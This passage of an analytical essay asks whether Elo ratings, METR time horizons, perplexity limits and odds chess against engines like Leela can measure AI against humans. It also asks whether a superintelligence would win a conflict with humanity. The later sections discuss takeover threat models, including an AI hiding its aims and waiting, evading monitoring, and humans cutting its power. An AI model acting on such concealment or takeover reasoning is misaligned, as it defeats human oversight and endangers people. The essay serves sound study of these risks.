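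METR's measure also builds people into its scale, but in a different way. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR estimates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. The shortest tasks in the original set were steps that take a software developer a few seconds, and the longest were research problems on which experts could make progress in eight hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. This puts tasks that are too easy for one model and too hard for another on a common scale. It assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, the same assumption that failed for the invented errands. The tasks are also mostly software, so an eight-hour horizon is weak evidence of how a model would handle eight hours of nursing.

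*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to ordinary paid work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. AI agents received the same instructions and files, and human judges compared their work with the freelancers'. In October 2025, the best agent's work was at least as good as the freelancer's in 2.5% of the projects. That result is more than a year old, and newer agents may do better.

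Mazeika and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings, with the human baseline fixed at 1,000. That baseline combines the strongest skills of many people, since an architect did the architecture and an animator did the animation. An agent rated below 1,000 could still be better than any single freelancer across all 240 projects. The combined baseline is the right comparison for a client who can hire a specialist for each job, but it is too demanding for a claim about AI and a typical person.

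The most widely quoted Elo ratings in AI compare models only with other models. On chatbot leaderboards, users see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer, and the ratings summarise the votes. A 100-point lead means that users prefer the higher-rated model's answer 64% of the time. The lead doesn't show how often users would prefer an answer from a doctor or a tax adviser. Chess ratings use the same formula, but a chatbot's rating of 1,500 can't be compared with a chess player's.

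### Perplexity as a limit relative to people

The question of a common scale became practical on 30 November 2026, when OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits could rise as safeguards improve. OpenAI proposed basing the limits on perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and called perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

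Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to every possible next piece, or token. If p_i is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score 0. Researchers measure this score after pretraining, the stage where a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, and also call it the pretraining loss.

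OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity of several models on the company's internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47% between GPT-3.5 and that model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

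Pachocki argues for perplexity because new abilities have kept appearing as it fell, while one benchmark after another became too easy. Perplexity can also reflect progress towards abilities that nobody yet knows how to test. But the history shows only that the abilities came with lower perplexity, and Pachocki says nobody could predict which ones would appear at which level.

Perplexity also has an unknown limit, like the rating of perfect play. Some text is unpredictable even for an ideal reader, so the loss can't reach zero. If the lowest possible loss were 0.40, a drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 17% of the avoidable loss, but if it were 0.65, the same drop would remove 55%. Pachocki expects small improvements near this floor to bring larger gains in intelligence, so equal drops in perplexity may not mean equal gains in ability.

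Anthropic's chief science officer replied within days. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own curve, but objected that pretraining loss ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. In that stage, a model practises tasks such as programming and solving science problems and is rewarded for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

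| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost level in perplexity but 22 points apart in capability. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Pachocki had already listed this weakness. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi found a similar case over a longer period: GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's curve, although they were released almost three years apart.

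Kaplan's other objections are about how developers would respond to such a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his argument that a company could, with almost no effort, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour that people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Loss measurements also can't be compared directly between companies, because each uses its own text and units, so one can compare the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves but not their heights.

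OpenAI's curve has no human point on it, which is a more basic problem for a limit "relative to people". Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* that people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, a 2020 model that no one would call superhuman in general. People write code and prove theorems without being especially good at guessing the next token. AI passed people on perplexity years before it could do most of their work.

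Kaplan would replace the single limit with a short profile of the capabilities that matter most for keeping control of AI. The profile would consist of an index of capability after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. The index would have flagged o3 before GPT-4.5, but it is fitted to models' results, so people would have to take the same tests before anyone could express a limit as a distance from human performance.

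## Superintelligence: what the step from a rating gap requires

In an even game, Stockfish would almost certainly beat Carlsen. Some writers infer from results like this that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. Written out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. In chess, a player with a much lower rating almost always loses.
2. Minds have an order of general ability, much as chess players have an order of strength.
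3. A superintelligence would be far above humans in that order.
4. Ability decides a conflict between humans and an AI in much the same way as it decides a chess game.

If all four are true, humans would almost certainly lose. The last premise is easy to overlook, but without it, an AI's greater ability does not imply that it would win. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats it as an open question whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

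The conclusion can be a qualitative claim or a numerical one. The qualitative claim is that a much more capable opponent usually wins. It requires only a clear order of ability and a contest in which ability counts for a lot. The numerical claim is that the size of the rating gap gives the odds. It requires additivity, a shared pool and the Elo formula's other assumptions. A gap of 1,200 points would give humans about one chance in 1,000 against a superintelligence, and a gap of 2,400 points would give them one in a million, but no measurement favours either gap.

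### The squirrel reply

In its second half, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* moves from chess to AI. Tessa, who has defended Elo ratings against Humman, mentions a book she is reading that predicts a superintelligence would kill everyone. Humman thinks this is obviously wrong. He says the idea of superintelligence has the same flaw as the idea that Assi is better than he is at chess, "as if he could beat me at any chess game, every time".

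Tessa doubts that an AI would have to beat every human at every mental contest, every time, to take over the world. She would bet on Assi against Humman anyway. Other International Masters might find weaknesses in Assi's play, she says, but that doesn't mean Humman could find or use them. She expects humans to be in Humman's position against a superintelligence.

Tessa is right that an AI doesn't have to be better in every situation to beat everyone. Stockfish beats everyone at chess even though it misjudges fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold a draw. But a weak player can sometimes win by exploiting a weakness that someone else found, as Pelrine did against the Go program KataGo. Finding that weakness took practice against an unchanging copy of KataGo, and a superintelligence might not allow such practice.

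Humman then says that "intelligence is not a single line on a single spectrum". Tessa asks whether there is no sense in which he is smarter than a squirrel. If intelligence having many dimensions meant that no machine could be smarter than a human, it would also mean that no human could be smarter than a squirrel.

Two minds with uneven skills can still be ranked if they are far enough apart, because almost any reasonable weighting of the skills gives the same order. A squirrel is better than a person at leaping between branches, and may be better at remembering where it buried its nuts, but it would rank first only if a few such skills got nearly all the weight.

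The reply supports an order but not a distance. To see the difference, take the scale in *What is superintelligence?* (2016), an introduction to the subject that warns in capitals that IQ doesn't really work this way. It puts rats at 10, chimps at 30, the village idiot at 60, the average human at 100 and Einstein at 200. Replacing each number with its base-10 logarithm keeps the order but changes the distances:

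| Gap | Original scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Average human over rat | 90 | 1.0 |
| Einstein over average human | 100 | 0.3 |

On the original scale, Einstein is slightly further above the average person than the average person is above a rat. On the logarithmic scale, the gap between the average person and the rat is more than three times the gap between Einstein and the average person. Both scales place people above rats, so that ordering can't show which scale is right. In chess, game results can be used to measure the distances between players, but there are no such results for people and rats.

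Ranking humans above squirrels also doesn't place anything above humans. Humman, who earlier denied that minds can be ranked, now agrees that he is smarter than a squirrel. But he says that a species with language and abstract thought has reached the top tier, where he and the mathematician John von Neumann are equals.

Tessa gives reasons to think that greater intelligence than his is possible. A superintelligence could read the whole scientific literature in an hour and remember it, run as a thousand copies that share what they learn, and fix flaws in its own code. The human brain has to fit through a woman's hips at birth and runs on about 20 watts, while an AI could fill large buildings and run on nuclear power.

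Humman replies that a mind that can simulate any process is as intelligent as a mind can be. He is appealing to Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Tessa points out that a vacuum-tube computer from 1945 would then be as intelligent as a person. Similarly, a patient beginner with unlimited time and paper could work out perfect chess play by following the proof of Zermelo's theorem, but would still lose to Assi in a game limited to an afternoon.

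So Tessa has the stronger argument about whether a superintelligence is possible. But her reasons don't show how many Elo points above humans it would score. Several of them are also about speed, memory and the number of copies, which aren't obviously amounts of a single quantity.

Humman comes closest to the missing premise about conflict when he says that faster thinking wouldn't reduce the number of experiments science needs, and that only human hands could do them. Tessa answers that many inventions came years after they had become possible, so a better thinker could have made them earlier. She adds that robots are improving, and that AlphaFold, an AI program, now predicts the shapes of proteins that researchers once had to work out in the laboratory. Both have a point, because thinking can replace some experiments but not all. The dialogue ends when two mosquito-sized robots land on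 Humman's and Tessa's necks and kill them, which makes Yudkowsky's view of the outcome clear but isn't evidence for it.

### An IQ of 6,455

A number for general ability wouldn't help much either. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455. He says we would have no idea what it could do. It might not have the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, because it could be a collection of special-purpose algorithms that are extremely good at IQ test questions and little else.

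The number is also meaningless because a modern IQ score gives a person's place among other people, with the average set at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. If scores followed a bell curve exactly, the highest among eight billion people would be about 195. A score of 6,455 is almost 424 standard deviations above the average, so there is nobody to compare the AI with. Older tests divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100. On that definition, a six-year-old with an IQ of 6,455 would have a mental age of 387.

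Unlike an IQ of 6,455, which can't be used to predict any result, a chess rating can be used to predict how a player will do against others in the pool.

Even with a good measure of intelligence, we would still need to know how much power a given amount of it brings. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans enormous power over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, objects that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. If Davis is right, equal steps in intelligence don't bring equal steps in power. This isn't reassuring, because the next small step could matter as much as the human one did, though a large one could also matter very little.

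A reader's comment at The Argument points out that humans are far more intelligent than *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria, but are nowhere near wiping it out, even though they would be much better off without it. The commenter says the same of rats, pigeons and poison ivy. This is a fair counterexample to the claim that the more intelligent side always gets what it wants. It is less reassuring about how humans would fare against an AI, because humans are easier to find than mosquitoes, breed far more slowly and depend on power stations and farms. The commenter also concedes that drastic enough measures might work, and an AI might be more willing than humans to take them.

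### Chess with pieces missing

Chess offers a way to weigh skill against resources, because the stronger player can start with some pieces missing. Players call this giving odds.

One amateur with a rating of about 1,100 tried it against Stockfish 14, which had an estimated rating of 3,549. In an even game, the formula gives Stockfish odds of 1.3 million to 1. The last column below uses the same formula to estimate how highly rated a player would have to be to score 50% at each handicap:

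| Stockfish starts without | The amateur's results | Rating needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | Lost all of a few games | none can be calculated |
| A rook | First draw after about 20 games, first win about 30 games later | about 1,700 |
| Two bishops | Lost, won, lost, won | about 1,100 |
| A queen | Won 9 of 10 | about 720 |

The amateur's method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. A pawn is usually counted as one point and a queen as nine, so at queen odds the amateur starts with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, or 30% more. After both sides have exchanged all their bishops and knights, the amateur has 27 points to 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish has few pieces left to set traps with.

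A rook is nominally worth only one point less than two bishops, but starting a rook ahead helped the amateur much less. Rooks usually stay in the corner during the opening, so the amateur had to survive it against an engine that still had nearly all its useful pieces. By the time the extra rook could join in, Stockfish had usually made up most of its deficit.

The amateur concluded that skill can't overcome every shortage of resources, and that humans might therefore defeat a more intelligent AI if they caught it early. The general point is hard to dispute, since no player can win with only a king. But these games are a poor guide to how large the shortage must be, because Stockfish is bad at playing with a handicap. It searches for moves that hold up against the best replies. When it starts a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, and Stockfish doesn't search for the moves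 that a person is most likely to answer wrongly.

For some years grandmasters also beat engines that gave them odds. In 2020 Jorden van Foreest beat Stockfish 2–1 with a two-pawn advantage, as Kaufman mentions in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM David Navara* (2024) lists four matches between 2020 and 2022 in which the engine Komodo, or its successor Dragon, started without a knight. The grandmasters won all four, by 5–1, 6–3, 4–2 and 4–2.

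Then developers built versions of Leela specially for odds games and trained them against programs that imitate human players. These versions avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated. The pace of the games matters too. Players have about a minute each for a whole game of bullet, a few minutes for blitz, somewhat longer for rapid, and an hour or more for classical chess. These are the main results against grandmasters:

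| Date | Grandmaster | Leela's handicap | Pace | Grandmaster's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Rapid and blitz | Won 7–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Rapid and blitz | Lost 4.5–9.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | Classical | Won 4.5–3.5 |
| By mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | Lost 2–14 |
| By mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Queen | Bullet | Drew the match |
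| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | Lost 4.5–9.5 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, in return for a knight | Blitz | Won 20–14 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating and received the same handicap. The main difference between their matches, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), was that Navara faced an ordinary Leela network set to avoid simple play, while Liang faced one trained for odds. By the Elo formula, Leela performed 147 points below Navara and 130 points above Liang. Two short matches are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but Nakamura's results make it hard to attribute it to chance. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) reports that Nakamura had expected the missing rook to help much more than it did.

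Benjamin's rating, 2,473, was much lower than Liang's, but he had far more time to think. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports that he won the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which have long been difficult for engines. He then drew five of the other six games.

Xiong's win was an exception. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several other grandmasters tried for the same $300 prize, but none came close to an even score at the pace Xiong played. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, and players often failed to win endgames while still a piece ahead.

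### What a handicap is worth in points

These games would fit easily into the Elo system if each piece were worth a fixed number of points. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes that assumption, valuing a pawn at about 200 points. It calculates that AlphaZero would drop from about 3,500 to about 1,500 without its queen, so a grandmaster should beat it reliably. But by December 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a person needed nearly the strength of an International Master, about 2,400, to break even in blitz against Leela without its queen. The rating needed would be lower in slower games, but the calculation doesn't account for the speed of the game.

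A piece is also worth fewer rating points between weaker players, who are more likely to lose one by accident. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the Leela odds bots, estimated that with a rating of 2,400 he could start without a knight and have an even game against a student rated 1,800. He also estimated that a player rated 1,800 could do the same against one rated 1,400, and a player rated 1,100 against one rated 900. The knight is therefore worth 600, 400 and 200 points in the three pairings. Kaufman thought it might be worth 50 among average eight-year-olds.

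The Jerusalem tournament showed how much Leela's results depend on its opponents' thinking time. In November 2025, 17 players with an average rating of about 2,170 played 31 classical games against Leela at rook odds, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, which corresponds to a rating of 2,321. In blitz games against some of the world's top 50 players, also at rook odds, its results corresponded to 2,909. Leela moved at blitz speed in both, so most of the 600-point difference came from how long the humans could think. Many of the Jerusalem players were young and probably better than their ratings, which would make 2,321 slightly too low.

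The engine's playing style matters as much as the time. Stockfish's games against the amateur suggest that someone rated about 1,700 would break even with it at rook odds. Leela Chess Zero puts the figure at about 2,400 for Leela in classical games. The two engines are about equally strong in ordinary chess, so their ordinary ratings don't show this 700-point difference. The size of the difference is uncertain because the Stockfish estimate relies on one player's results and assumes the formula is accurate for a very lopsided score.

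Results from public games are even less reliable. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games on Lichess, suggests that these results may make Leela look stronger than it is. People who start winning often stop or move on to a harder handicap, while those who keep losing play on. Many players also copy the bot's fast pace and make more mistakes than usual.

The outcome of an odds game therefore depends on the missing pieces, the time each side has and how well the engine models its opponent's habits, as well as on the two ratings. In a conflict, humans would start with nearly all the factories, armies and power stations, while an AI might have speed, copies of itself and surprise. Nobody knows how to convert these advantages into rating points, so even an exact rating gap wouldn't give the odds.

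Estimates of how large an advantage people need to beat a chess engine went out of date quickly, which matters to anyone relying on humanity's advantage in resources. One commenter guessed that people would still reliably beat an engine at queen odds even after trillions of dollars of training. Hobbyists have since produced a bot that runs on a home computer and beats most people at queen odds in fast games. Strong players with enough time can still win, so the guess may still be right about them. But a handicap that is large enough against today's program may not be enough against one trained for that situation.

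### What a rated game has and a conflict lacks

A conflict differs from a rated game in more than its unequal starts. Chess has fixed rules that both players know, and a player can't win by unplugging the opponent or bribing the arbiter. In a conflict, each side can look for moves that the other hasn't thought of. An AI that expected to lose could hide its aims and wait. Humans could refuse to build it, or cut off its electricity while they still controlled the supply.

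It isn't clear whether this freedom makes ability count for more or for less. Some people argue that since chess leaves more room for skill than tic-tac-toe, the real world must leave more room still. Others point to weather forecasting, where a brilliant meteorologist is much better than the rest of us at predicting the day after tomorrow, but hardly better at predicting whether it will rain on a particular day next year. A war or a struggle for power includes both problems where skill helps a lot and problems where it hardly helps, and a clever side would try to rely on plans that don't require long forecasts.

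A rating also needs repeated games. Yudkowsky argues in an article for *Time*, quoted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that humanity wouldn't get a second attempt because everyone would be dead after the first failure. If he is right, the danger is greater, but a rating would be impossible to calculate. Suppose an AI won the only conflict. It would win half the time if the two sides were evenly matched and almost every time if humans were hopelessly outmatched, so its win would favour the second explanation by only two to one.

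It also matters who the players are. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat two definitions of superintelligence as the same. One is an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and the other is an AI smarter than humanity collectively. Exceeding each person is easier than exceeding all of them working together.

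In chess, the difference between beating one human and beating many working together may be small. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* offers to bet that AlphaZero would win 100 games before losing one to all the world's grandmasters, who would choose one move a day together. Nobody has tried this. A team can combine its members' knowledge, but it still plays one move at a time. In most other work, a thousand people can do a thousand things at once, which is how humans build aircraft and run hospitals that no individual fully understands. On the other hand, people may fail to cooperate, and some may side with the AI. Humans may also have other AIs on their side, so there might be more than two players.

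There is also no pool of opponents from which to rate humanity or a superintelligence. Humanity as a whole has never fought anything that could be placed on the same rating list as a superintelligence, and its victories over wolves and smallpox don't give it a useful rating.

### Successive models as a ladder

If a superintelligence beat humans every time, measuring the gap would require a pool that included agents of intermediate strength, each of which sometimes beat the next stronger one. Weaker engines connect Stockfish to human players in this way.

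Successive AI models might provide that series, since developers release new ones every few months and can keep the old ones. Developers could test each model against its neighbours in hacking contests, negotiations and strategy games, and test people against the models nearest to human level. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 study, expresses a weaker AI's chance of successfully supervising a stronger one as a function of an Elo gap.

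This is the best answer to the objection that nothing connects the two ends, and it would make part of the numerical claim testable. Suppose each model scores 76% against the one before, a gap of 200 points. After ten steps the gap is 2,000 points, or odds of 100,000 to 1. But if each gap were 40 points too large, perhaps because each model had learned its predecessor's weaknesses, the true total would be 1,600 points and the odds 10,000 to 1. Only contests between models several steps apart would reveal the error, as with Tang and colleagues' chain of players.

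A ladder of related models might also not reveal a weakness they all share, as KataGo's games against itself didn't reveal its weakness to the ring. So the ladder would need people and unrelated programs at many of its rungs, not only at the bottom.

The ladder also stops at the strongest existing model. Its builders could forecast how the next model will do in the same contests, with the same rules and equal starts, and check the forecast within months. To turn the result into odds for a conflict with a superintelligence, they would have to extend the ladder to an untested system and guess what each side would start with.
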